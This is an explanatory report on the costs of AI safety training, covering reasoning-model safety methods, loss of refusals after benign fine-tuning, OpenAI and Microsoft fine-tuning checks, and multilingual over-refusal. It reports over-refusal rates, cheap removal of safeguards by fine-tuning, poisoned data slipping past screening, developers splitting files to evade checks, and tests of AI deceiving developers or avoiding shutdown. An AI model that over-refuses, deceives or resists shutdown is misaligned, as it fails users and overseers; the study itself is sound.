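In the two-parameter example, this gives the same result as before, because the dot product was negative. If the safety gradient were (2, 1), the dot product would be 2, and a step to improve safety would improve reasoning too. SAVeR² would leave that gradient unchanged, while orthogonal projection would reduce it to (0.8, −0.6) and remove the benefit to reasoning.

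Sun and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek reasoning models. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while its average on five general tests fell from 65.50 to 64.82. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models' averages on the general tests rose slightly. The paper describes these results as effectively eliminating the tax. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that a firm selling a coding assistant would notice.

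That model also refused more harmless requests. Averaged over three tests, it refused 4.67% of them before safety training and 47.67% after SAVeR² training. When the training included harmless requests that look dangerous, the model refused 22.33%, but its average safety score on two tests was 96.05 instead of 98.99.

### Moving the work into pretraining

All these methods leave the safety work to whoever trains the finished reasoning model. A provider could instead do some of it during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, mixing about 1% synthetic documents into the usual text. In these stories, articles and lectures, an AI could do something like deceive its developers or avoid being shut down, but chooses not to.

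The tests were short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. A base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for one trained with the extra documents. The gap remained after instruction tuning and safety training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the models chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

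The average score on seven general tests fell by two to four percentage points, which Tice and colleagues call a minimal safety tax. Some individual scores fell more. When the documents were included throughout pretraining, the score on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74%, and the score on everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. Each kind of training was run only once, so part of this could be chance.

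Each run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which few downstream developers could afford. But adding the documents only in a final stage of a billion tokens worked nearly as well. After post-training, a model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that saw the documents throughout. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the final stage takes about 36 of the 20,000 hours. The provider would pay for it once, and every developer who used the model would get both the better behaviour and the slightly lower scores.

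This wouldn't yet replace safety training for the developer of a model like s1.1-32B. The scenarios test whether a model would scheme or seek power, while Huang and colleagues' harm score tests whether it answers harmful requests. Tice and colleagues also did no reasoning training, so their results don't show whether the benefit would remain after it.

### A law or one recipe?

Huang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The later results suggest that the biggest losses came from their method of fine-tuning every parameter on a narrow set of refusals in an unfamiliar style. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same data and changed only how the weights could be updated, and most of the loss disappeared.

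Losses also vary widely for the same dataset. After training on STAR-1, s1.1-7B lost 17.1 points in Xie and colleagues' experiments, while DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model lost only four in Sun and colleagues'. The two groups used different sets of tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large gap would be unlikely if losses followed a fixed law.

Huang and colleagues left open whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect as fine-tuning on written refusals. Sun and colleagues' comparisons partly answer this. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, with a single reward for safe answers and no projection, lowered the scores of the three smaller DeepSeek models by between about one and four points.

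In Fu and colleagues' tests, larger models did not always have a lower tax. The tax from SafeChain on Qwen3 models fell from 12.67 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 5.11 at 1.7 billion and zero at 8 billion, but among the DeepSeek models, the larger one had the higher tax. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had no tax, but SafeChain did not make it safer either, as its average rate of harmful answers rose from 27.33% to 34.00%.

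Most of the remedies still leave the model a few points worse on some test, and several models refuse many more harmless requests than before. The best recent result is from Latif and colleagues, who used only 30 training prompts to cut the unsafe answers of VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, from 15.4% to 9.9%. The model got just one fewer of 200 mathematics problems right. However, the researchers trained the model once, used the same AI judge to grade both the training and the test, and did not measure over-refusal on a separate set of harmless requests.

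Nearly all these numbers come from university groups working with models of 32 billion parameters or fewer and about a thousand safety examples. The main exception is SAVeR², which Sun and colleagues also applied to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 Huawei chips. R1's score on MMLU, the only general test in that comparison, fell from 86.63 to 85.29. Large providers also don't usually add safety training as a separate step after reasoning training. DeepSeek used R1's final stage of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. A 30-point loss in s1.1-32B is therefore poor evidence of how much safety training would weaken a commercial model.

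It is better evidence of what could happen to a small firm that trains its own reasoning model and then fine-tunes it on a downloaded set of refusals. LoRA is the easiest remedy to try first, since it needs no new data and less computing than full fine-tuning. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested its safety only with harmful requests, so the firm summarising hospital notes would still have to check whether the model had started refusing ordinary questions about drug doses.

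## Safety lost when a developer fine-tunes on ordinary data

Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes makes a model less safe, even when the developer isn't training it to reason. When this happens, the developer damages alignment that the provider had already paid for and supplied with the model, and must either pay to repair it or sell a less safe product.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them. Both models answered more harmful requests afterward. In a 2024 policy brief for Stanford University, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues added that someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can do so cheaply. Most developers have no such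 intention, but the researchers warned that these developers may weaken the safeguards without knowing it.

### Harmful answers after harmless training

In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety models lost when fine-tuned on five tasks that a business might want done. They fine-tuned five instruction-tuned models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on each task, for one pass through the data. They then asked every model 700 harmful questions and used a separate language model, trained to judge safety, to identify harmful answers.

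Before fine-tuning, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the questions and Qwen 7B to 2.4%. The table shows the results after fine-tuning with no harmful examples. Task scores run from 0 to 100, but each task has its own measure.

| Task | Mistral 7B: task score before | Mistral 7B: task score after | Mistral 7B: harmful answers after (%) | Qwen 7B: harmful answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
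| Writing SQL database queries | 0.0 | 81.4 | 13.7 | 3.1 |
| Writing Bash commands | 0.0 | 40.8 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Summarising chats | 29.5 | 54.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Spotting abstracts polished by AI | 8.4 | 97.4 | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Spotting toxic prompts | 49.8 | 84.0 | 9.6 | 2.6 |

In their main text, Yang and colleagues report only the increases for Bash, the worst of the five tasks. On that task, Mistral went from 82 harmful answers to 149 (21.3%), and Qwen from 17 to 33 (4.7%). Averaged over all five tasks, the rates were 15.2% for Mistral and 3.7% for Qwen. Gemma 2B became very slightly safer on every task, and neither of the two Llama 2 models rose above 1.3%.

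The gains in task performance were far larger, although starting scores of zero exaggerate them. The SQL measure counts only exact matches, so the original model may have written working queries in a different form. For the firm that summarises hospital notes, the closest task is summarising chats. Fine-tuning Mistral on that task nearly doubled its score and increased its harmful answers by about half.

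The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and Yang and colleagues used a low one. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including medical exam questions and translation, at the same rate and at one ten times higher. The higher rate usually gave better task accuracy and a much greater loss of safety. A developer who chooses the rate only for accuracy will therefore tend to pick the more damaging one.

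Results on newer models are mixed. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families on 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Gemma 3 1B often complied with twice as many harmful requests afterwards. Qwen3 0.6B mostly complied with fewer, possibly because the training had damaged it more generally. Models of 3 to 4 billion parameters changed less when tested in English. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability, so a developer can't infer from a steady score on a general test that a model is still safe.

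The best counterevidence comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, they objected that earlier researchers had chosen their training settings almost arbitrarily, and instead followed accuracy on the task, as a practitioner would. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. Accuracy was usually highest after the fifth pass, and by then Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave more harmful answers on average.

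### Mistakes by automatic judges

Some of the measured loss of safety is a scoring error. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, it answered harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's automatic safety judge, marked many of those letters as unsafe. The model had lost the ability to reply sensibly, which is a serious fault in a product but not a loss of safety.

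In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. A judge flagged 5.2% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% after, averaged over three training runs. They also checked the judge's verdicts against people's.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of those runs without knowing which model had written them. They found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, while the automatic judge had found 14.1. A fourth reader, one of the researchers, found no rise. When the team repeated the experiment on IBM's Granite 4.1, the judge found a larger rise, but only two of the four readers found one. Other studies that rely only on an automatic judge, such as Yang and colleagues', may also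 report figures that are too high.

### Why harmless data weakens refusal

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier research for why fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model less safe. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer and relies on a small share of the model's parameters. Models also tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining, which used far more data.

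The first explanation is that fine-tuning changes how the model begins its replies. A safe model refuses because it is likely to open with something like "I can't help with that". When a developer trains it on thousands of examples that all answer the request directly, direct openings become more likely, even for requests the model used to refuse. Once a reply has begun by complying, the rest of it tends to comply too.

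In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss as catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have also used to explain InstructGPT's lower test scores. After training on 5,000 school mathematics problems, their version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 66% of harmful requests. They had done the safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples, and it was probably easier to undo than Meta's. The rate of harmful answers from Meta's chat version of the same model never exceeded 0.9% on Yang and colleagues' tasks, though those tasks involved different data and gentler training.

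Two experiments suggest that what a model learns matters more than how much its weights change. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared training a Llama model on human-written answers to general questions with training it on its own answers. Training on its own answers damaged its safety much less. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that safety data harms a reasoning model's reasoning less when it is in the model's own words. It is unclear which models Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues used, because their paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions, which would have had little safety training to lose.

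Nikkumbh and colleagues changed Tiny Aya's weights at random, by as much as fine-tuning had changed them. The share of Korean answers that were flagged rose by 0.3 percentage points in one test and fell by 0.3 in another, whereas fine-tuning had raised it by 14.1 points.

### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest repair is to add some harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the developer's training data. Alssum and colleagues added 250 to their 5,000 mathematics problems. They got the best balance with a method called dark experience replay, which minimises:

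L_task + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

The training loss has two terms. The first, L_task, is the ordinary error on the developer's data. The second covers harmful requests. For each harmful request x, z holds the scores that the safe model gave to every possible next token before fine-tuning, and f(x) holds the current model's scores. The second term grows as f(x) moves away from z, and λ sets its weight.

The method reduced harmful answers from 66% to 0.5%, but accuracy on the developer's own task, mathematics, fell slightly, from 24.8% to 22%. Over-refusal may be the larger drawback. In a harder test, with harmful examples hidden in the developer's data, the method raised refusals of harmless requests from 1.3% to 14.4%.

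The choice of safety examples can matter more than their number. Zhang and colleagues added one for every 100 task examples (about 70 to 100 in all). Without safety examples, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers 20.2% of the time, averaged over the seven tasks. Random examples from the public dataset Aegis reduced that to 7.5%, but random examples from another, BeaverTails, raised it to 59.2%. Zhang and colleagues blame noisy examples. BeaverTails includes both safe answers and answers labelled harmful, so a random sample may well have taught the model some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent.

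Their own method, DataRx, looks for refusals that the model has not already learned. It scores each candidate like this:

score = R(reference refusal) − R(model's own answer)

R measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state for typical refusals rather than for typical harmful answers. Suppose a reference refusal has an R of 0.30. If the model already refuses that request, its own answer might have an R of 0.28, so the example scores only 0.02 (0.30 − 0.28). If the model complies, its answer might have an R of −0.25, so the example scores 0.55 and is worth including. Picking examples this way brought harmful answers down to 4.3% with Aegis and 13.7% with BeaverTails.

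Task accuracy mostly stayed within about two points. Llama's score on medical exam questions went from 62.4% to 61.4% with DataRx. Exceptions included Mistral's score on school mathematics, which fell from 54.4% to 51.2% with DataRx's choices from BeaverTails.

A developer can also have the original model write the refusals. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies each of 47 refusals by Tiny Aya to the training data. In the two runs reported as the main result, the judge flagged 6.2% of Korean answers, close to the original model's 5.2%. Training took 82 minutes instead of 76 in the one run where they compared times directly, and the refusals had no detectable effect on the task. But the refusals answered requests from the same collection used for testing, which probably made the repair look more effective than it would be on other requests.

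Over-refusal moved in the opposite direction to harm. The original model refused 24 of 250 harmless English requests that looked suspicious. Plain fine-tuning reduced that to between 15 and 18, and the repaired models refused between 33 and 38. A developer who compares only the two fine-tuned versions will see false refusals roughly double after the repair.

Developers may be able to avoid some of the false refusals that safety examples cause. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that safety examples which give only the reasons against a request cause fewer false refusals than examples containing a refusal phrase. This held at every dataset size tested, from 256 to 2,048 examples. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that as developers add more safety examples, each addition improves safety less and over-refusal rises, which is another reason to prefer a small, well-chosen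 set.

### Restoring weights after fine-tuning

A developer who has already finished training can instead put some of the provider's original weights back. Yang and colleagues do this by running 256 harmful requests through the model and averaging its internal state at a layer about two thirds of the way through. They call this average Δ for the original model and Δ_f for the fine-tuned one, and try to minimise:

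loss = −cos(Δ, Δ_f)

The cosine is 1 when the two averages point the same way, so the loss is lowest when the fine-tuned model represents harmful requests as the original did. Suppose a weight was 0.40 in the provider's model and is now 0.43. It becomes a candidate for resetting to 0.40 only if lowering it would reduce the loss. The method resets the 0.2% of candidates with the strongest effect, then repeats this for up to 20 rounds. If performance on the task drops too far, it puts some of the developer's weights back.

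Yang and colleagues tried this on 125 fine-tuned models. On average, harmful answers fell from 33.25% to 1.74%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. These averages mostly reflect models trained on data more dangerous than ordinary data, because the training data for 100 of the models included harmful examples. Among the models trained only on harmless data, the five Mistral versions lost an average of 1.9 points in task performance and the five Qwen versions lost about 0.1. Mistral's score for summarising chats fell from 54.6 to 52.0, so the developer kept about nine tenths of its gain from fine-tuning.

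The repair may also cause over-refusal. In Gemma 2B, it raised the cosine similarity between the model's internal states for harmless and harmful requests from 0.81 to 0.97. Yang and colleagues point out that this helped the model refuse harmful requests it used to answer. The same change could also lead the model to refuse harmless ones.

### Testing before release

Testing does not change the model, so it does not directly affect the model's performance on the developer's task. But it may lead the developer to choose a less accurate version, such as one trained at a lower learning rate.

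A developer who runs only one test could easily mistake luck for a successful repair of the model's safety. Fraser and colleagues trained the same Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend repeating the safety test in every language the product serves, and running harmless requests past the same judge to check whether the judge is now flagging more of everything. They also recommend having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The computing is cheap, as the team's 43 cloud jobs cost a total of $39.60 at list price, although the main training ran on a laptop. The reading is harder to arrange, because a firm with four engineers might not employ anyone who reads Korean, and one reader's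 main comparison covered 225 pairs of answers.

### Who should pay for the repair

Henderson and colleagues want providers to invest more in safeguards that last through fine-tuning, and to share the tools customers need to restore safety afterwards. They also want customers warned that fine-tuning may remove safeguards, because a customer who relied on them could face liability. Their example is an educational app for schoolchildren whose maker doesn't realise that customising the model has made it unsafe.

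The best argument for making providers bear the alignment tax is that they can do the safety work once, with better materials. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies keep their safety guardrails private, even when they release the models. A provider already has the data from its own safety training, while thousands of developers would each have to find or write theirs. Zhang and colleagues' results with BeaverTails show that a developer who downloads the wrong dataset to make a model safer can make it much less safe.

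Providers that run a fine-tuning service control the training, and Alssum and colleagues consider them responsible for what the resulting models produce. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service on the same two datasets that had made the open-weight models more harmful, and it became less harmful. They suspected that OpenAI had added safeguards somewhere in the process. They paid between $17 and $38 to train each model, so any safeguards still left the service at a price a small firm could afford.

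The case for making developers responsible for the repair rests on incentives and knowledge. The developer chooses the data and the learning rate, and benefits when a higher rate improves accuracy. If the provider had to repair the lost safety, the developer would have little reason to choose a lower rate. The developer also knows who will use the product. A tool that writes database queries for a company's own analysts may need very little repair, while the school app needs a lot. If the provider protected every customised model to the standard of the school app, the analysts' tool would refuse requests unnecessarily.

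The argument for making providers responsible is stronger for hosted services, where the provider can add safety examples to every customer's training run and check the result. It is weaker for open-weight models, because the provider never sees the developer's data or the finished model, and Henderson and colleagues found no safeguard that could guarantee safety after fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to do the repair and testing, regardless of who is legally responsible. The provider could still make both much easier by publishing a few hundred examples of good refusals and a safety test with each model.

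## Safety checks on customers' fine-tuned models at OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, do some of this testing for customers who use their fine-tuning services. They can do this because customers' data and finished models stay on the companies' computers. Both refuse to release a model that fails. The checks save customers some work, but a customer whose model fails has to repair it or give it up, often without knowing what was wrong.

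### From upload to deployment

At OpenAI, a fine-tuning job begins when the customer uploads a file of at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI checks the file's format and screens its content. If the content fails, training never starts. In the error message, OpenAI says that either too many examples violate its usage policies or the file is intended to make the model produce output that violates them.

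If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then tests how it behaves. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, sexual content, violence, propaganda, instructions for crime or self-harm, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. Each category has its own pass threshold, which the guide doesn't give. If too many of the model's answers in any one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model.

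Having 13 separate thresholds gives a harmless model more chances to fail. If it had a 1% chance of failing each category through bad luck, and the categories were independent, its chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the real chance for each category. A model that fails one category is also probably more likely to fail another, which would lower the 12% figure.

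Microsoft also checks twice, as it explains in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. Before training, it looks for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm in the customer's data. If it finds any above a set severity, the job fails. After training, it holds a simulated conversation with the model and blocks the model if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have set up their own content filters. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check.

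OpenAI is less clear about charges. In its billing guide for reinforcement fine-tuning, one of its training methods, OpenAI says it doesn't bill for time spent on safety checks of the data or the finished model. That doesn't commit it to refunding the training of a blocked model. In May 2026 a developer called thomas11 asked in *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?* about a job that OpenAI had blocked for "harassment", although the training data was for a specialised computer language. OpenAI's automated support later told the developer that there had been no charge because the job had failed.

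### What a failure costs the developer

After a failed safety test, the developer has to look up which categories the model failed, find or write better examples, and train a new model, which has to go through the same test. OpenAI points developers to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, for ideas about which examples to add. It also advises developers to run their own evaluations, since its categories may not cover everything that matters in a particular product.

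Even with a full refund, the developer pays for this labour, which can easily cost more than the training. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens when it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, according to *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024). At that price, a job with 3 million tokens cost $75, which would pay for an hour or two of an engineer's time.

If OpenAI rejects a developer's training file, the developer may not be able to fix it by removing data. OpenAI's definition of violence covers any content that depicts death or physical injury, which, taken literally, includes a good share of hospital notes. A firm that summarises hospital notes could not delete the ones about injuries from a rejected file, because its customers need summaries of those too.

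### Complaints about rejected files

Developers with this problem have posted on OpenAI's and Microsoft's forums. In the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, an academic who was training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse said OpenAI had rejected the training file, which contained some crude language. OpenAI's support staff suggested removing the offending examples. The academic objected that the model would then no longer be comparable with earlier ones, then tried a public benchmark of political tweets and got the same error.

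Microsoft's customers have met the same obstacle. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote that Microsoft had already approved her organisation to change its content filters. The organisation's training job still failed because the data contained violent examples, which it needed to train a classifier. The check may well have worked as designed in such cases, but it applies the same limits to someone building a detector of violent content as to someone building a chatbot.

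Other developers said that their files were clean. One developer reported in *Fine-tuning blocked* that OpenAI's public moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, flagged nothing in a dataset even at a very strict cut-off of 0.001. OpenAI rejected the file for all its GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5. Another developer reported much the same result in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* and asked whether OpenAI applied a hidden limit to the file as a whole. Nobody from OpenAI answered in the thread.

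The public tool seems to be a poor predictor of the private check's results. One developer in the academic's thread removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool had flagged, and OpenAI still rejected the remaining 883. Another had trained successfully on examples that the tool did flag. OpenAI may have good reason to use a different check, since ordinary data can weaken a model's safeguards even when no single example is harmful. But developers have to find out by trial and error what will pass, and some described splitting their files and submitting each piece separately.

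Cleaning data for Microsoft with OpenAI's tool is even less reliable, because Microsoft runs its own check. Cohen (2024) tried this in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, with data that included film and television dialogue. The job failed again, and Microsoft didn't say which lines caused the failure. The script he posted set a strict threshold but never used it, so it removed only what the tool flagged at its normal setting.

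### Results that changed from one run to the next

A developer who trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analyses reported a different problem in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*. After a new model failed OpenAI's safety test, the developer retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and random seed. This time the model failed. OpenAI replied that it had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that developers might need to wait a day or two before retrying rejected jobs.

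OpenAI gave almost the same reply, word for word, in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, where the safety test had crashed and the models hadn't failed it. The planner's model may have hit the same fault, in which case its failure had nothing to do with its behaviour. When a developer asked for a record of the error, OpenAI's representative had nothing more to share, and another developer wrote that the errors were continuing.

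Errors in the safety test recurred in May 2026. A log posted in *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* shows a job that trained for 45 minutes and produced a finished model, after which the safety test hit internal errors on all three attempts. The developer had seen this three times with two different base models, and asked whether a model in that state was usable.

File screening could also be erratic. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a developer described submitting two jobs at once with the same data, except that the standing instructions were labeled "system" in one and "developer" in the other. One job finished, and OpenAI blocked the other because of its data.

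### How often the checks are wrong

These are individual reports, and most give only the developer's side. People rarely post on a help forum when their job goes through, so the posts don't show how often jobs are blocked. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft appears to have published the share of jobs it blocks or the share it blocks by mistake, and no independent study seems to have measured either.

The closest thing to a false-rejection rate comes from developers who were training on images. In the forum thread *Image fine tuning, false positive content policy violation*, one developer said that OpenAI had wrongly rejected about 100 out of 22,000 pictures, or 0.5%, and another, wguo6358, put the figure at almost 80% for a set of industrial photographs. An OpenAI employee agreed that the system sometimes blocks images incorrectly. But wguo6358 later noticed human faces in the photographs, which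 OpenAI doesn't allow, so many of those rejections were probably correct. Other complaints about clean files could have similar explanations that nobody posted.

The same employee explained that OpenAI had kept its error messages vague to prevent abuse. A precise message helps an honest developer fix a file, but an attacker can also use it to learn what to hide.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) studied datasets with a few harmful examples hidden among harmless ones. OpenAI's file screening was ineffective against these datasets, probably because they had too few harmful examples to reach the threshold. The researchers guessed that OpenAI avoided a stricter threshold because it would reject too many harmless files.

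The researchers also found some evidence of wrongful blocking. OpenAI blocked versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that they had trained on text from BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books, with no harmful examples added. Another GPT-4o model trained without harmful examples passed. The researchers call BookCorpus relatively benign, but novels can contain sex and violence, so the blocks may not have been mistakes. A handful of runs is also too few to estimate how often wrongful blocking happens. That would require people to review a random sample of blocked jobs, which only the providers have.

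The checks may still have done some good. They are one possible reason why Fraser and colleagues' GPT-4o mini became less harmful after fine-tuning.

### OpenAI closes the service

New customers can no longer use OpenAI's service, and the remaining customers will soon lose access. The dates in the table come from OpenAI and, for October, from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026).

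| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models stop working |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini models stop working |

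The last two dates are so close that a customer who trains a model on the last possible day can use it for little more than a week. Customers could not have known this in May, when OpenAI said fine-tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. It did not announce the January shutdown until 14 October. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that this is three months' notice, while OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months for models of this kind.

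OpenAI explained the closure of the service in an email to developers, which Sawers (2026) quotes in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company said that fewer uses required fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". One developer on the forum wondered in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* whether OpenAI wanted to save money, and another in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* thought it was short of computing power, but neither offered evidence.

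Safety is not among the reasons that Sawers quotes. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter notice period when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI has not said that this exception explains the three months. Screening customers' models must have added to the service's running costs, but nothing published shows that this affected the decision. On present evidence, the closure therefore shouldn't count as an alignment tax, even though it takes away developers' freedom to adapt the models.

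If OpenAI's explanation is right, its own training now does much of what customers used to do by fine-tuning, and most of them should be better off, though some don't expect to be. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters wrote that a prompt was not enough to give them a consistent personality, even with a system that looks up relevant text and adds it to the prompt.

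### Checks on every request

OpenAI recommends that these customers move to GPT-6 Luna, one of its newer small models. Digital Matters reports that Luna costs less per token than any of the four models it replaces. But Luna reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down and raise the total cost. It can also break older software that relies on the model to call other programs.

Developers who move to a newer model also face a different kind of safety check. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used automatic classifiers to rate the risk of requests from a developer's product. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model, so a few persistent users could shut down a product for everyone else.

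Developers can reduce this danger by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each user, with every request. OpenAI can then block that user instead of the organisation. It recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. The developer has to build them into the product, disguise any personal details, and stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block would be hard for the developer to correct.

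Safety checks can also make end users wait. When OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold back the answer while it runs more checks, and it suggests that developers show a loading symbol in the meantime. If the request fails the checks, the user gets no answer. OpenAI doesn't say how long the delays last or how often they happen.

For now, OpenAI blocks identifiers mainly over suspicious activity in biology and chemistry, so the classifiers are much more likely to affect a company that sells software to laboratories than one that sells an advertising tool, which may never notice them. A company whose beneficial work in the life sciences needs a less restricted service can apply to OpenAI's special access programme, but it must meet the programme's criteria.

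### Keeping a custom model

OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. It doesn't give a price or say whether the offer covers fine-tuned versions.

Microsoft will run its fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models for longer, until 31 March 2027, according to davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026). But developers had to become fine-tuning customers for those two models by 31 March 2026, more than a month before OpenAI announced the closure of its own service. Developers have more time with GPT-4.1, because Microsoft plans to run fine-tuned versions for a year after it stops training new ones.

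Hosting a fine-tuned model on Microsoft's service can be expensive for a small product. Each deployed model incurs an hourly charge whether or not anyone uses it, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. OpenAI charged per token for fine-tuned GPT-4o at launch, so a firm with few requests paid little. Microsoft deletes a deployment after 15 days without use, though the developer can deploy the same model again.

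Sawers reported in May 2026 that developers could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models, and could fine-tune Anthropic's Claude through Amazon. A developer who switches to either has to train again from the original data, because OpenAI doesn't give customers the weights of their fine-tuned models.

The remaining choice is an open-weight model. Microsoft's service offered four in preview in May 2026, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b. A developer can also download one and train it elsewhere. Nobody can then reject the training file or shut the model down, but the developer has to do all the safety testing that OpenAI used to do.

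## How the cost of safety training differs between languages

Testing a model is harder for a developer whose customers don't speak English, because the model can behave differently in their languages. Providers do most of their safety training in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) concludes that this training disadvantages users of other languages more than English speakers. Its figures support this for two of the four models tested.

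### Comparing a model with a copy that doesn't refuse

Yoon and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemma 3 27B, and two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen3 32B. They gave the same prompts to each model and to a copy of it with refusals disabled. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged which answer was more helpful, with instructions to prefer the one that gave more of what the user had asked for. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time.

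All the prompts were harmless but looked risky, since obviously safe questions would not trigger a model's safety training. They came from two tests of over-refusal. *XSTest* (2023) has short English questions, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. *OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, and a language model wrote its prompts by rewording harmful requests until they were harmless. The paper gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, a borderline request that a model should still answer. OR-Bench-Hard is the subset closest to the line between harmless and harmful.

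The researchers took 100 prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each language L, they then calculated what they call the Safety Cost:

Cost(L) = P(judge prefers the copy's answer | L)

The marginal cost is the difference from English:

Marginal cost(L) = Cost(L) − Cost(English)

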